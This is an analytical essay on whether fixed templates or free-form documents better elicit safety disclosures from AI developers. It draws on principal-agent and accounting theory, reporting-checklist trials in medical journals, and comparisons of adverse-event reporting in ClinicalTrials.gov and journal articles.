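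The template also depends on honest answers. A guarded developer might admit to only half of the listed risks, and the template would then reveal 3.4 risks, barely more than free text. The figure for the open question is also optimistic for such a developer. If the question revealed 30% of the unlisted risks, the same share as in guarded free text, a template whose listed fields still worked well would reveal 6.6 risks.

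The most debatable figure is the 10%. It implies that a candid developer who would mention 60% of the unlisted risks on a blank page would mention very few of them on a form. If the developer still mentioned 60%, the template would reveal 7.8 risks even without an open question. The case for free text therefore depends heavily on whether forms discourage people from looking beyond the listed risks.

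### Whether measured work displaces the rest

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, give the standard reason to expect this. A worker has several tasks, and the burden on the worker depends on the total attention they take. If the employer pays more for one task, the worker shifts some attention to it from the others. They show that the best contract can be a fixed wage that ignores measured performance, as opponents of incentives based on educational tests had argued.

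A safety team with 100 hours could face the same problem. If the regulator judges its work by completeness, it makes sense for the team to spend all 100 on the form's fields rather than on checking whether, say, an ambulance system struggles with calls made through an interpreter. Even a diligent team acting in good faith may therefore tick boxes, because that is what its regulator rewards.

Disclosure could also make the product itself worse. In *The Real Costs of Disclosure*, Edmans, Heinle and Huang (2013) distinguish "hard" information, which a firm can disclose, from "soft" information, which it cannot. They show that a policy of disclosing more hard information leads managers to improve it at the expense of the soft kind, even if disclosure itself is free. An AI developer might similarly improve its model's score on a published test while neglecting a danger for which no test exists,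 which would make its documents look better even as the model became less safe.

The best reply to the displacement argument is that a company that never intended to look for unlisted dangers would not have spent the time it takes to fill in a form on that search anyway. A legal duty may also persuade it to hire a larger safety team. The argument is more worrying for a small, careful developer with fixed staff hours.

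Regulators could also reduce the problem by measuring more things, which would give workers less reason to concentrate on a few. However, IZA World of Labor's *Multitasking at work* warns that extra measures complicate a reward system and that firms must decide how to weight each one. A longer form would have similar drawbacks. Dividing the work may be better, and Holmstrom and Milgrom treat job design as an important way to control incentives. One team could fill in the form while another, not judged on completeness, looks for what the form has missed. Outside auditors could do the second job if they were free to choose their own measures, as Brundage and colleagues recommend.

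### Uniform and flexible accounting standards

Accounting theorists have studied a closely related choice, between rules that treat every firm alike and principles that firms apply with judgement. Schantl and Wagenhofer (2021), in *Principles-Based versus Rules-Based Accounting Standards*, model firms that must report whether a project's chance of success is above or below a benchmark. Every project costs 1. One type pays 2 if it succeeds, so it is worth funding when its chance of success is above 50%. The other type pays only 1.5, so its chance must be above 67%. A single benchmark of 60%, for example, would turn away some good projects of the first type and approve some bad ones of the second. Separate benchmarks would avoid both mistakes, but inspectors would have to establish each project's type, which costs more.

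Schantl and Wagenhofer find that the better approach depends mainly on penalties. With low penalties, the flexible standard is unworkable. With somewhat higher penalties, the uniform rule may still be preferable because it deters misreporting more strongly. With high penalties, the flexible standard leads to better investment. But if investigators make mistakes, very high penalties can do harm by punishing honest firms. If investigators can identify only broad groups of projects, the best standard is a hybrid.

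*A positive theory of flexibility in accounting standards* (Dye and Sridhar, 2008) compares rigid and flexible standards when the value of a standard also depends on how many firms use it. In Schantl and Wagenhofer's summary of the model, a rigid standard produces a report about average profitability, with some noise and a bias common to all firms. A flexible standard produces a report about the individual firm, but the firm can manipulate it at a cost. Flexibility tends to be better when manipulation is expensive.

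For AI, this suggests that the case for bespoke documents should strengthen as enforcement improves. Without enforcement, neither format would be very informative. Under weak enforcement, fixed answers have the advantage because inspectors can check them easily. Strong enforcement would let a regulator hold each developer to a standard that suits its system. At present a developer can slant a free-form safety document at little risk, which favours fixed questions.

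Uniform rules can also be manipulated. Dye (2002), in *Classifications Manipulation and Nash Accounting Standards*, distinguishes the official standard from the "shadow standard" that firms actually follow. Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in an accounting scandal, structured deals to keep liabilities off its books, and specific accounting rules made this easier. Similarly, a developer with an alert set at 30 serious mistakes could reclassify a borderline case as minor and report 29.

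Supporters of templates can reasonably reply to the argument for flexibility that a form can fix the questions and let each developer set the values, as with the ambulance service's alert threshold. In the models behind that argument, uniformity means one benchmark or one method for everyone.

A mixture of strict rules and professional judgement may be better still. Chicago Booth's *A Guide for More Accurate, Transparent Financial Reporting* describes a model by Pingyang Gao, Haresh Sapra and Hao Xue in which strict rules apply when the evidence is weak, to prevent manipulation, and professional judgement applies once the evidence is sufficient. In AI safety, a developer whose model failed a fixed test could not argue that it was safe anyway, and a developer whose model passed would still have to explain why the system was safe.

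These accounting models all concern a quantity that everyone can name in advance, such as a project's chance of success, so they are a better guide to disclosing known risks than to discovering unknown ones.

### Predictions that evidence can test

Almost every version of the theory predicts that fixed fields will raise completeness, so finding such a rise would do little to settle the argument.

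More specifically, Dye's account predicts that the same author, describing the same work, will disclose unwelcome results more often in a required field than in free text. Clinical trials offer a good test, because researchers often report the same trial in both a structured registry and a journal article. The difference should also shrink where nobody checks the answers. If unchecked forms elicit as many unwelcome results as checked ones, then asking the question affects disclosure more than the theory allows.

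If the displacement argument is right, authors with a template will mention fewer problems that the template doesn't list than similar authors without one. This is harder to test, because someone has to know about the problems that both documents left out. A checklist score can't reveal those problems, but later accidents or an independent inspection might.

If supporters of flexibility are right, free-form documents should differ in ways that match real differences between systems. Boilerplate of the kind that researchers have found in company filings would be evidence against their view, particularly where vague wording carries no penalty. It would also be evidence against mixed formats if companies used it to answer the open questions. If an open question revealed only 10% of the unlisted risks, the total in the table would be 5.8, the same as for the template without the question.

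## Randomised trials of reporting checklists and writing templates

Medical journals have run experiments on whether asking authors for particular facts makes them report those facts. Authors often left out what readers most needed. *Impact of a web-based tool (WebCONSORT) to improve the reporting* (Hopewell, Boutron and colleagues, 2016) reports that, in a sample of 616 clinical trial reports from December 2006, 47% did not define the main outcome and three-quarters did not explain how the researchers had stopped staff from foreseeing which treatment the next patient would get.

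Reporting guidelines list the minimum that a research paper should contain. CONSORT, which dates from 1996, covers randomised trials of medical treatments and has 25 items in its 2010 version. ARRIVE, from 2010, has 20 items for experiments on live animals, including how the researchers housed the animals and chose how many to use. STREAM applies the same idea to AI model reports. CONSORT and ARRIVE are content lists, since authors choose their own wording, and each comes with a checklist on which authors note the page that addresses each item.

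Medical researchers could test these checklists by random assignment because a large journal receives thousands of manuscripts a year. If editors pick at random which authors must fill in a checklist, the two groups should otherwise be alike, and assessors can score the papers without knowing which group they came from. A regulator overseeing a dozen frontier developers could not learn much this way, and it would have to treat competitors differently under the same law.

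### A checklist that nobody checked

Hair, Macleod and colleagues (2019) report the IICARus trial at the online journal PLOS ONE in *A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance*. Between March and June 2015, they randomly assigned 1,689 manuscripts about animal experiments to two groups. For 845 manuscripts, the journal emailed the authors that they had to complete an ARRIVE checklist before the manuscript could go forward. The other 844 went through the usual process. Authors, editors and peer reviewers did not know about the study.

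The requirement was less strict than the email implied. If authors did not send a checklist, the journal asked once more and then let the manuscript proceed. Nobody compared the completed checklists with the manuscripts.

PLOS ONE accepted 672 of the papers, 332 from the checklist group and 340 from the other. (The abstract gives the total as 762, which must be a misprint, because its own figures for the two groups add up to 672.) Two trained assessors independently answered 108 questions about each paper, and a third settled their disagreements. The team used 100 of these questions to judge whether each paper met ARRIVE's 38 subitems.

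No paper in either group met all 38 subitems. The median paper met about 15 in the checklist group and 14 in the other. The only subitem that clearly improved was animal husbandry, such as food, temperature and hours of light, which 74.1% of papers described adequately with the checklist and 52.1% without it. An author can look up and add these details in a few minutes. But by the time a paper reaches a journal, it is too late to plan the sample size properly, so an author who didn't do so can only admit the omission.

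No paper met all 38 subitems, but that standard is hard to meet even when compliance with each subitem is high. If every paper had a 95% chance of meeting each subitem, and the subitems were independent, only 14% of papers would meet all 38. The checklist may also have had a small general benefit that the trial could not confirm. The checklist group scored higher on 29 of the 38 subitems, mostly by a few percentage points, while the researchers had planned for enough papers to detect a rise from 30% to 50%. Results for subitems from the same papers are probably correlated, so this count is only weak evidence of a benefit.

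Asking for a checklist made little difference to the papers. Only 31 of the 332 accepted papers in the checklist group lacked a completed checklist, and excluding those hardly changed the results. The request raised the median time in the editorial office from six days to nine.

This is a warning for regulators who rely on content lists without checking the documents they receive. The comparison with California is inexact because a developer there can face a penalty for ignoring the law, while the PLOS ONE authors risked almost nothing.

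Endorsing a guideline without asking for a checklist seems to achieve even less. Leung, Rousseau-Blass and colleagues (2018), in *ARRIVE has not ARRIVEd*, compared papers on animal welfare and pain relief from journals that did and did not mention ARRIVE in their instructions to authors. In 2015, authors fully reported 60.5% of the items in the journals that mentioned ARRIVE and 60.2% in the others. This was an observational study of seven journals, but it gives no sign that the endorsement helped.

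### Prompts during and after writing

In *Impact of an online writing aid tool for writing a randomized trial*, Barnes, Boutron and colleagues (2015) suspected that researchers use checklists too late, when they have already finished a manuscript and do not want to rewrite it. They built a writing tool called COBWEB and tested it on 41 master's and doctoral students. Each student had four hours to write the methods section for a real clinical trial from its protocol, the detailed plan that researchers write beforehand.

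The section had six parts, including randomisation and outcomes. For three of them, chosen at random, the tool showed the relevant CONSORT item above the text box, with bullet points on what to include and an example of good reporting. For the other three, students saw only an empty text box. Assessors who did not know which parts had come with prompts then looked for key facts that the researchers had chosen in advance.

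The students scored an average of 7.1 out of 10 with the tool and 5.0 without it. The 95% confidence interval for the difference, roughly the range of effects that fit the data, was 1.5 to 2.7 points. The largest gain was in describing the trial's design, where the average rose from 2.7 to 8.1. The tool did not clearly improve descriptions of outcomes or blinding (keeping people unaware of who received which treatment). The published articles about the same trials scored 5.4 on the parts that students wrote with the tool, although the assessors knew which texts were published.

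Of these experiments, COBWEB comes closest to testing a template with open boxes. The control version already had a separate box for each topic, so the improvement came from the prompts and examples inside the boxes. An AI form with a large blank space under the heading "Monitoring" may therefore help much less than one with prompts for a threshold, a checking interval and a response, and an example of a good answer.

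However, the test was easy in two ways that matter for AI. The scoring followed the same guideline as the prompts, so students using the tool had more or less seen the marking scheme. They also had the facts in front of them and received credit for pointing out anything the protocol lacked, so they did not need to investigate anything and had no reason to hide a weakness. An AI developer may have to run new tests to fill in a form, and may have a reason to hide poor results.

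Hopewell and colleagues tested a more tailored checklist at a later stage. Authors at 46 journals who were revising their manuscripts entered the type of trial and treatment into a website called WebCONSORT. Half of them, chosen at random, received a checklist customised to their trial, while the rest received only a tool for diagramming how participants moved through the study. In the 197 reports the team analysed, authors with the customised checklist adequately reported an average of 51% of the chosen items, against 47% for the others. The confidence interval for the difference was −2 to 10 percentage points.

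Unlike COBWEB, WebCONSORT gave no instructions or examples for each item, and its users were working researchers. It also came later. The two trials can't show which of these differences mattered most.

Many users also had trouble with the tailoring. For 43 of the 197 reports, they chose the wrong special checklist or missed the right one. The team had to exclude another 127 manuscripts, mostly because they did not describe randomised trials, even though journals had been told to send invitations only for such trials. An AI form that adapted its questions to each system would have the same weakness, and some developers would have a motive to pick the category with the fewest questions.

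### Sending incomplete papers back

*Effect of an editorial intervention to improve the completeness of reporting* (Blanco, Schroter and colleagues, 2020) may be the most useful trial for a regulator, although it is one of the smallest, with 24 manuscripts at the journal BMJ Open. Every manuscript came with a completed CONSORT checklist, yet before peer review the manuscripts adequately covered an average of fewer than five of eight core items. *Reporting of 3Rs Approaches in Preclinical Animal Experimental Studies* (Kousholt, Præstegaard and colleagues, 2023) also reports mismatches between checklists and papers, although only three of the papers examined included a checklist.

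For 12 of the BMJ Open manuscripts, a doctoral student who knew CONSORT well used the authors' checklist to find each item and then wrote a list of specific requests. If a manuscript described a trial only as "double-blind", for example, the student asked the authors to state exactly who had been unaware of the treatments. The other 12 manuscripts had ordinary peer review.

After revision, the average score was 7.0 out of 8 with the extra check and 5.7 without it. Adjusted for the manuscripts' starting scores, the difference was 1.4 items, with a confidence interval of 0.3 to 2.6. These figures include estimates for six manuscripts that the journal rejected before revision. Without those six, the difference was 1.75 items. The difference disappears only under the extreme assumption that none of the rejected manuscripts in the checked group would have improved and all of those in the other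 group would have received perfect scores.

Both groups had submitted checklists, so the trial measured the value of checking them. The forms were still useful, because the student could see from them where to look.

*Effect of using reporting guidelines during peer review* (Cobo, Cortés and colleagues, 2011) tested a similar idea on 92 papers at the Spanish journal Medicina Clínica. For 51 of them, a senior statistician wrote an additional review asking for items missing under the relevant guideline. Overall quality improved in 43% of these papers and in 20% of those with only ordinary reviews. On the trial's main measure, a five-point quality scale, papers with the additional review gained 0.25 points more than the others, though the confidence interval (−0.05 to 0.54) just included zero.

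Authors followed the statistician's suggestions less closely than those of the ordinary reviewers. Cobo and colleagues attribute this to how hard it is to meet high methodological standards so late in a project. For instance, researchers who had no reason for their choice of sample size would find it hard to explain when asked.

*Reminding Peer Reviewers of Reporting Guideline Items to Improve Completeness* (Speich, Mann and colleagues, 2023) describes two trials in which journals emailed peer reviewers a list of ten important items that are often reported badly, and asked them to check for each one. One trial covered 243 published reports of clinical trials and the other 178 published protocols. Neither found a clear benefit. Speich and colleagues suggest that unpaid reviewers may have been too busy to take on another task, or may have known no more about the guidelines than authors did.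 An earlier trial at Medicina Clínica, described in *Statistical Reviewers Improve Reporting in Biomedical Articles* (Cobo, Selva-O'Callagham and colleagues, 2007), also found no benefit from suggesting guidelines to reviewers.

The trials used different scales, so the two results in each row of the table can be compared only with each other.

| Trial | What authors or reviewers received | Papers analysed | With it | Without it |
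|---|---|---|---|---|
| IICARus (Hair and colleagues) | Request for a checklist at submission | 672 | 39.5% of subitems (median) | 36.8% |
| COBWEB (Barnes and colleagues) | Prompts and examples while writing | 41 student drafts, half of each with prompts | 7.1 out of 10 | 5.0 |
| WebCONSORT (Hopewell and colleagues) | Customised checklist at revision | 197 | 51% of items | 47% |
| Blanco and colleagues | Expert check and specific requests | 24 | 7.0 out of 8 | 5.7 |
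| Cobo and colleagues | Additional guideline-based review | 92 | 43% of papers improved | 20% |
| Speich and colleagues, trial reports | Reminder to peer reviewers | 243 | 69.3% of items | 66.6% |
| Speich and colleagues, protocols | Reminder to peer reviewers | 178 | 46.1% of items | 45.6% |

The clearest gains came when someone showed authors exactly what to add, either as they wrote or after reading what they had written. The two trials that tested this were the smallest, so the effects may be smaller in larger trials. But the results fit the theory that a required answer is more useful when somebody is likely to check it.

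Blanco and colleagues' student took an average of 87 minutes to check each manuscript, which is a lot for a journal like PLOS ONE, with around 44,000 submissions a year. Regulators of frontier AI have far fewer documents. Checking one report from each of twelve developers at that speed would take about 17 hours. Even if an AI report took ten times as long as a medical paper, one official could finish in little more than a month. The official might not need to be very senior. *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers* found that trained junior researchers with a CONSORT-based tool detected poor reporting more accurately than journals' usual processes did. National authorities in the EU may have many more technical files for high-risk systems, and would probably have to check a sample.

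### Why the Nature journals did better

In May 2013, the Nature group of journals made a checklist mandatory for authors in the life sciences, and reporting improved much more than it did in IICARus. *Did a change in Nature journals’ editorial policy for life sciences research* (2019) compared 443 of the group's articles from before and after the change with 436 articles on similar topics in other journals. The study was not randomised, but the comparison with matched articles helps rule out a general improvement across science as the cause.

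The study's main outcome was whether articles on animal studies addressed four safeguards against bias: random assignment, blinding, a sample size calculation, and an account of any animals left out of the analysis. Before the change, none of 203 Nature-group articles addressed all four. Afterwards, 31 of 189 (16.4%) did. In the other journals, one article did so in each period.

Much of the improvement came from authors stating that they had not taken a precaution. The share of articles reporting some blinding rose from 4% to 23%. Among the other articles, the share that mentioned blinding, typically to say there was none, rose from under 2% to 55%. These statements counted as compliant because readers who know that an experiment lacked blinding can treat its results more cautiously.

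This is encouraging for the "not tested" box discussed earlier, since many authors disclosed a weakness when a form included a direct question about it. Disclosure may have been fairly easy for them because the journals still published their papers. A developer that admitted it had not tested for a dangerous ability could face a delayed launch or an investigation, so it might be less willing to disclose this.

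The rise in reported blinding probably reflects better reporting more than better experiments, because most authors would have first seen the checklist after finishing their laboratory work. The study describes the improvements in experimental design as "much more modest" than those in transparency.

Several differences could explain why the Nature checklist did better than the one at PLOS ONE, most obviously enforcement. *A checklist is associated with increased quality of reporting preclinical biomedical research* reports that Nature sent a manuscript to reviewers only after receiving the checklist, and asked for an updated one with every revision. PLOS ONE let authors proceed without a checklist. The Nature group's editors were also more closely involved, whereas nobody at PLOS ONE followed up on what the authors had written.

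The stage of writing at which a checklist is introduced explains less of the difference in results. The main study of the Nature journals places their checklist at the revision stage, which would be even later than in IICARus. Blanco and colleagues also intervened late and still had a clear effect. Early prompts may well help, as they did in COBWEB, but a late request can work if someone follows it up.

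The two studies' results differ partly because they defined success differently. Meeting four items is much easier than meeting 38, and the Nature study's results would have been worse by the stricter standard. But Hair and colleagues also looked at the same four safeguards, and only 0.9% of papers in their checklist group covered them all, compared with 1.5% in the other group, so the studies still differ when judged by the same standard.

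The Nature journals also removed their length limits on methods sections when they introduced the checklist, according to *Two Years Later*, a study of how journals applied ARRIVE. Some authors may previously have left out details for lack of room, so the improvement can't be credited to the checklist alone or to enforcement alone. Together with Blanco and colleagues' trial, though, it is fairly good evidence that a regulator should budget for reading and returning forms before it spends much effort perfecting them.

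### Completeness and undiscovered problems

All these studies assessed what authors wrote, so a clear description of a badly flawed experiment could score full marks. Barnes and colleagues looked for key facts in the text, and Cobo and colleagues used a scale for rating the research report, not the research. None of the assessors visited a laboratory to check whether a paper was accurate, or counted the mistakes authors found in their own work because of a checklist.

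One ARRIVE item comes close to hazard reporting, as it asks for details of important adverse events, such as unexpected harm to the animals. In IICARus, 21.7% of papers in the checklist group met this subitem, compared with 16.5% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Nearly four in five papers in the checklist group did not meet it, even though the journal had sent their authors a form asking about adverse events. Some of those authors may have had no adverse events and not thought to mention this, so the figure does not show how many concealed one. Trial registries, which ask for harms in fixed fields, offer a better test of concealment.

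The trials also did not test the displacement argument. If COBWEB's prompts had led students to omit an important problem that CONSORT does not cover, their scores would not have fallen.

None of these trials involved AI documentation or companies' disclosures to investors, but Barnes and colleagues' design could be adapted to AI. Researchers could give safety teams a test system with, say, ten planted faults, six of which are covered by a template. Each team would examine half of the system with the template and half with a blank page, and the researchers would count how many faults of each kind it reported. Unlike a completeness score, these counts would show whether the template helped teams find the six faults it covers and whether it made them more likely to miss the other four.

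## The same clinical trials in a structured registry and in journal articles

Researchers who run a drug trial in the United States often report its results both in ClinicalTrials.gov, a government database with fixed fields, and in a journal article, where they choose most of what to include. Both accounts cover the same patients, so a harm that appears in only one reflects a difference in reporting. Comparisons of the two accounts cover deaths, hospital stays and other results that a drug company might prefer to leave out, whereas the checklist experiments mostly measured how fully authors described their methods.

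### What the registry requires

A 2007 US law requires researchers to post the results of many drug and device trials within a year of completion, whether or not a journal publishes them. Since September 2009, they have also had to post harms, recorded as adverse events. An adverse event is any unwelcome medical occurrence during a trial, even if the treatment did not cause it. It is serious if, for example, it kills or disables the patient, threatens their life or leads to a hospital stay.

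Training slides from the National Library of Medicine, which runs the registry, list three compulsory tables. One covers all serious adverse events, another covers other adverse events that affect more than 5% of patients in at least one treatment group, and the third covers deaths from any cause. The US health department (HHS) added the third table through a rule that took effect on 18 January 2017, *Clinical Trials Registration and Results Information Submission*. Before then, researchers could list a death among the serious events, but the registry had no separate field for deaths.

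### Serious harms missing from articles

Riveros, Dechartres and colleagues (2013), in *Timing and Completeness of Trial Results Posted at ClinicalTrials.gov*, compared the registry entries and journal articles for 202 drug trials. They counted a report of serious adverse events as complete if it gave the number in each treatment group, and set similar minimums for other results.

| Type of result | Complete in the registry | Complete in the article |
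|---|---|---|
| How many patients started, dropped out and entered the analysis | 64% | 48% |
| The treatment's main effect | 79% | 69% |
| Adverse events | 73% | 45% |
| Serious adverse events | 99% | 63% |

The registry led by 10 percentage points for the main effect and by 36 points for serious adverse events. This fits disclosure theory's prediction that required fields make the most difference to unwelcome news. In addition, 29 articles but no registry entries listed only the adverse events that differed significantly between treatment groups.

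Deliberate concealment is probably not the main explanation, though. Among the 20 trials with purely academic funding, 15 registry entries reported adverse events completely, but only one article did. The gap was smaller in industry-funded trials, where 73% of registry entries and 50% of articles reported them completely, even though companies have more to lose from bad news. Academic researchers may have had less space, less help or less interest in side effects.

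An article might also omit serious events because there were none. Paladin and Pranić's *Reporting of the safety from allergic rhinitis trials registered on ClinicalTrials.gov* (2022) found that articles on hay-fever trials were more likely to leave out any mention of serious events when the registry entry showed zero.

In *Comparison of serious adverse events posted at ClinicalTrials.gov* (2015), Tang, Ravaud and colleagues sampled 300 trials whose registry entries listed at least one serious adverse event. They found matching articles for 202. Of these articles, 26 did not mention serious events and four reported that none had occurred. The registry listed more than ten serious events for 12 of those 30 trials and more than 100 for six.

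Another 33 articles gave only partial figures. The remaining 139 gave a number for each group, but in 44 of them the number differed from the registry's. The registry usually had the higher number, often by 30% or more. Only 33 of the 300 trials had an article with matching numbers and a full account of what the events were.

Tang and colleagues' method could not detect trials whose researchers reported serious events only in the article. Toomey, Adams-Phipps and colleagues (2025), in *An analysis of controlled human infection studies registered on ClinicalTrials.gov*, checked for serious events missing from either source. In controlled human infection studies, researchers deliberately infect volunteers, for instance to test a vaccine. Five volunteers had serious events reported only in the registry, and none had serious events reported only in an article.

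Some of the events missing from the journal articles were highly relevant to the treatment. *Side-effects of MDMA-assisted psychotherapy*, a review of trials that combined MDMA with therapy, counted 13 serious events in registry entries and nine in the trials' journal articles. One of the four missing events was suicidal behaviour in a patient who had received MDMA.

### What happened when the registry added a field for deaths

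The 2017 rule shows the effect of adding a single field, for deaths, to the registry. Before the rule, the registry was often a worse source on deaths than journal articles. Of the hay-fever trials that Paladin and Pranić studied, 35 finished before the rule. For those trials, 17 articles stated whether anyone had died, but only four registry entries did. For the ten later trials, every registry entry stated this, but only four articles did.

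Other studies show the same change. Jerčić Martinić-Cezar, Pranić and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Between Clinical Trial Registry Entries and Journal Publications in Transfusion Medicine*, examined 45 trials whose results mostly date from before the rule or soon after it. Deaths were reported in 60% of the articles and 44% of the registry entries. By the time of the COVID-19 pandemic, the registry reported deaths more often than the articles did. Strikić and Pranić (2026), in *Evaluation of consistency in adverse event reporting between trial registry and publications*, found that all 68 registry entries for COVID-19 drug trials covered deaths, compared with 54 of the 68 articles, even though death was an obvious outcome to report for this disease.

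The most detailed comparison, in *Assessing the Completeness of Safety Reporting in Clinical Trials* (Camasso, Herring and colleagues, 2026), covers 60 knee-replacement trials that started before the rule and 32 that started after it. The share of registry entries that covered deaths rose from 62% to 97%. The share of articles that did so, which the rule did not affect, rose from 13% to 22%. The true effect on the registry may be larger, because some of the earlier trials finished after the rule began and so already had to fill in the new field.

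The fields next to it did not improve. The share of registry entries reporting serious adverse events was 47% in both periods, and an overall score for seven items did not change significantly. The 47% is far below the 99% that Riveros and colleagues found, probably because Camasso and colleagues counted an entry only if it gave the number of events, whereas the registry requires the number of patients affected. In a study of cancer trials discussed below, all 36 registry entries gave the number of patients with serious events, but only ten gave the number of events.

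An AI regulator that adds a field to a standard format should therefore expect to get answers to that field's question and little else. Most of the answers may be "none". In the knee trials that started after the rule, 28 of the 31 registry entries that covered deaths reported zero. These zeros are still useful, because when an article doesn't mention deaths, readers can't tell whether there were none or whether they went unreported.

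### Harms specific to a drug or disease

Registries have looked weaker on harms that matter for a particular kind of treatment, such as dangerously low blood sugar in diabetes or bleeding after a stroke. The main evidence comes from Wieseler, Wolfram and colleagues (2013), in *Completeness of Reporting of Patient-Relevant Clinical Trial Outcomes*. They worked at IQWiG, the institute that assesses treatments for Germany's health system, and had access to unpublished clinical study reports, the long reports that drug companies prepare for regulators.

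The team had full study reports for 101 trials and looked for 1,080 outcomes that matter to patients. The study reports had complete information on 86% of these outcomes, compared with 39% for articles and registry reports combined. Registry reports had complete information on adverse events in general for 41 trials, and articles for 21. But for harms of special interest for the drug or disease, articles had complete information on 66 outcomes and registry reports on 34.

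Those counts are out of all 101 trials, but only 65 had an article and only 50 had a registry report, so the counts favour articles. The last two columns of the table correct for this. For the special harms, the corrected figures are based on the assumption that the 321 outcomes were spread evenly across the trials, at about 3.2 each.

| Type of harm | Complete in registry reports | Complete in articles | Share where a registry report existed | Share where an article existed |
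|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adverse events overall | 41 | 21 | 82% | 32% |
| Serious adverse events | 37 | 24 | 74% | 37% |
| Patients who left the trial because of adverse events | 42 | 51 | 84% | 78% |
| Harms of special interest | 34 | 66 | about 21% | about 32% |

The correction reduces the articles' lead on special harms from about two to one to about three to two. Factors other than format may explain even this smaller lead. Only 29 of the trials had both an article and a registry report, so most of the comparison is between different trials. The registry reports came from drug companies' own registries and an industry website, so none of them followed the US legal requirements. The study is therefore weak evidence that a compulsory template misses specific harms.

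*Reporting of harms in oncological clinical study reports* (Paludan-Müller, Créquit and Boutron, 2021) provides a better test. It covers 42 trials of newer cancer drugs and checks for the same items in study reports, two official registries and articles. One item was the number of patients with an adverse event of grade 3 to 5 on the standard scale for cancer trials, where 3 is severe and 5 is death. A severe event may not count as serious, since a patient can have a dangerously low blood count without going into hospital.

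| Item | Study reports (37 trials) | ClinicalTrials.gov (36) | EU register (20) | Articles (32) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a serious adverse event | 37 | 36 | 19 | 16 |
| Patients with an event of grade 3 to 5 | 36 | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| Deaths due to adverse events | 34 | 0 | 15 | 12 |
| Patients who stopped because of adverse events | 32 | 28 | 17 | 25 |

Every ClinicalTrials.gov entry gave the number of patients with a serious event, as the law requires. None gave the number with a grade 3 to 5 event, although 14 of the 32 articles did. Many of these severe events may be in the registry's tables under their medical names, but a reader can't tell which were severe.

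So the claim that fixed fields miss specific harms is partly true. A general form for all of medicine leaves out the grades that cancer doctors rely on, and authors who could choose their own content often included them. But a form with a section for cancer trials could include grades too. A general AI template might similarly need separate sections for areas such as medical systems and recruitment software, and someone would have to keep them up to date.

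The study reports did best on all but one of the items in the table. They are long documents that follow an international guideline on structure and content. Research cited by Wieseler and colleagues found a median length of about 450 pages of text and main tables, plus 550 pages of detailed listings. Their advantage may come as much from this detail, and from having a regulator as the reader, as from their format. Drug companies also chose which reports to give to IQWiG, which did not receive full reports for 62% of the trials it had assessed.

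### Harms below the threshold

Fixed fields can also lose information through their cut-offs. The registry requires researchers to list non-serious events only if they affect more than 5% of a trial group. Suppose 300 people take a drug and another 300 take a placebo. Fifteen people on the drug lose their sense of taste, and nobody on the placebo does. If the drug had no effect on taste, the chance of all 15 being in the drug group would be less than one in 30,000. The researchers still would not have to list the loss of taste, because 15 out of 300 is exactly 5%.

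Researchers may use a lower threshold for reporting non-serious events in their articles than in the registry. In the hay-fever trials that Paladin and Pranić studied, the median threshold was 5% in the registry and zero in the articles. Of the 45 articles, 24 reported more non-serious events than the registry did, and 12 reported fewer. In the COVID-19 trials, too, the number of patients with non-serious events was more often higher in the article than in the registry.

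Toomey and colleagues counted how many volunteers in the infection studies had adverse events that appeared in only one source. Between 696 and 818 had events reported only in the registry, and between 257 and 348 had events reported only in articles. These are ranges because some of the reporting was ambiguous. On these figures the registry was the better single source, but someone who read only the registry would still have missed hundreds of people with adverse events.

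### The form and the legal duty

ClinicalTrials.gov differs from a journal in more than its format. Researchers are legally required to post results and can be fined up to $10,000 a day if they don't. Registry staff also review each submission before it appears and can ask for corrections. Riveros and colleagues suggest this review may partly explain why entries are so complete. Such checks also helped in the BMJ Open trial. Nobody has compared the registry's form with and without the legal duty, so these studies can't show how well a voluntary template would work.

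A few details suggest that the fields themselves affect what gets reported. EU legislators voted in 2014 to require results in the EU's trial database as well, but entries in the two registries differ. In the cancer trials, 15 of the 20 EU entries included deaths due to adverse events and none of the 36 American entries did, most likely because the forms differ.

The knee-replacement study provides another hint. Camasso and colleagues judged that the law covered 27 of the 32 trials that started after the 2017 rule. Only one registry entry left out deaths, so the field was filled in for at least four of the other five trials, even though the law didn't require it. Five trials is a tiny sample, and the researchers had to infer which trials the law covered.

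*Duty to Warn*, an article defending the suicide warning on antidepressants, describes a review of 142 trials of six psychiatric drugs. Of the deaths recorded in the drug companies' own registries, 62% were missing from the journal articles, as were 53% of the suicides. The legal requirements of ClinicalTrials.gov can't directly explain this gap, although the companies may have had other reasons to keep thorough registries.

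Many researchers ignore the duty to post results. Toomey and colleagues found that researchers had posted results for only 66 of 264 completed infection studies (25%), while 59% of the studies had a link to at least one article. The median delay before posting was 1,382 days, nearly four years. Tang and colleagues also describe compliance with the law as low, despite the fines.

All the comparisons of completeness leave out trials with no registry results, which makes the registry look better than it is. As a rough illustration, suppose Toomey and colleagues' posting rates and Riveros and colleagues' completeness rates both applied to the same 100 completed trials. Researchers would post registry results for 25 trials, and about 25 of those (99%) would have complete figures for serious events. They would publish articles on 59 trials, and about 37 of those (63%) would have complete figures.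 The public would then get complete figures for more trials from articles, even though a registry entry is more likely to be complete. The two rates come from different kinds of research, and posting may be much better elsewhere, but the calculation shows that the benefits of a good form can be lost when researchers don't file their results.

Journal articles can also be missing. Riveros and colleagues looked for articles on trials with results posted in the registry and found none for half of them, so the registry was the only one of the two sources for those trials.

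Missing documents should be a smaller problem for frontier AI than for the EU's more numerous high-risk systems, because a regulator can easily see which frontier developers have not filed. Sending reminders is cheap and may help, since Tang and colleagues cite a study in which reminder emails to researchers significantly increased the posting of trial results within six months.

### Posting an event and recognising a danger

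A completed registry field can contain the wrong number. Paludan-Müller and colleagues compared the registries with the full study reports and found that the number of patients with a serious adverse event differed in 15 of 32 trials. It also differed in five of the 13 articles that gave it. The number of patients who stopped because of adverse events differed in about nine trials in ten, for both registries and articles. Some of these differences may come from legitimate choices about what to count, but there is no sign that registry figures are more accurate than those in articles.

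A correct entry may also tell readers very little about the treatment. The five serious events that Toomey and colleagues found only in the registry were a fractured wrist, an early breast cancer, parasites in the blood, a ruptured Achilles tendon and a blood clot in the lung. The registry entries contained no discussion of whether the deliberate infection had caused any of them. The infection probably didn't cause the fractured wrist, and an author might reasonably have left that out. The blood clot is harder to dismiss, because although one clot in a small study means little, several across similar studies could reveal a danger. Researchers can only find such a pattern if everyone records events that seem irrelevant at the time. This is a good argument for fixed fields in AI incident reports, where a single odd failure may look like bad luck.

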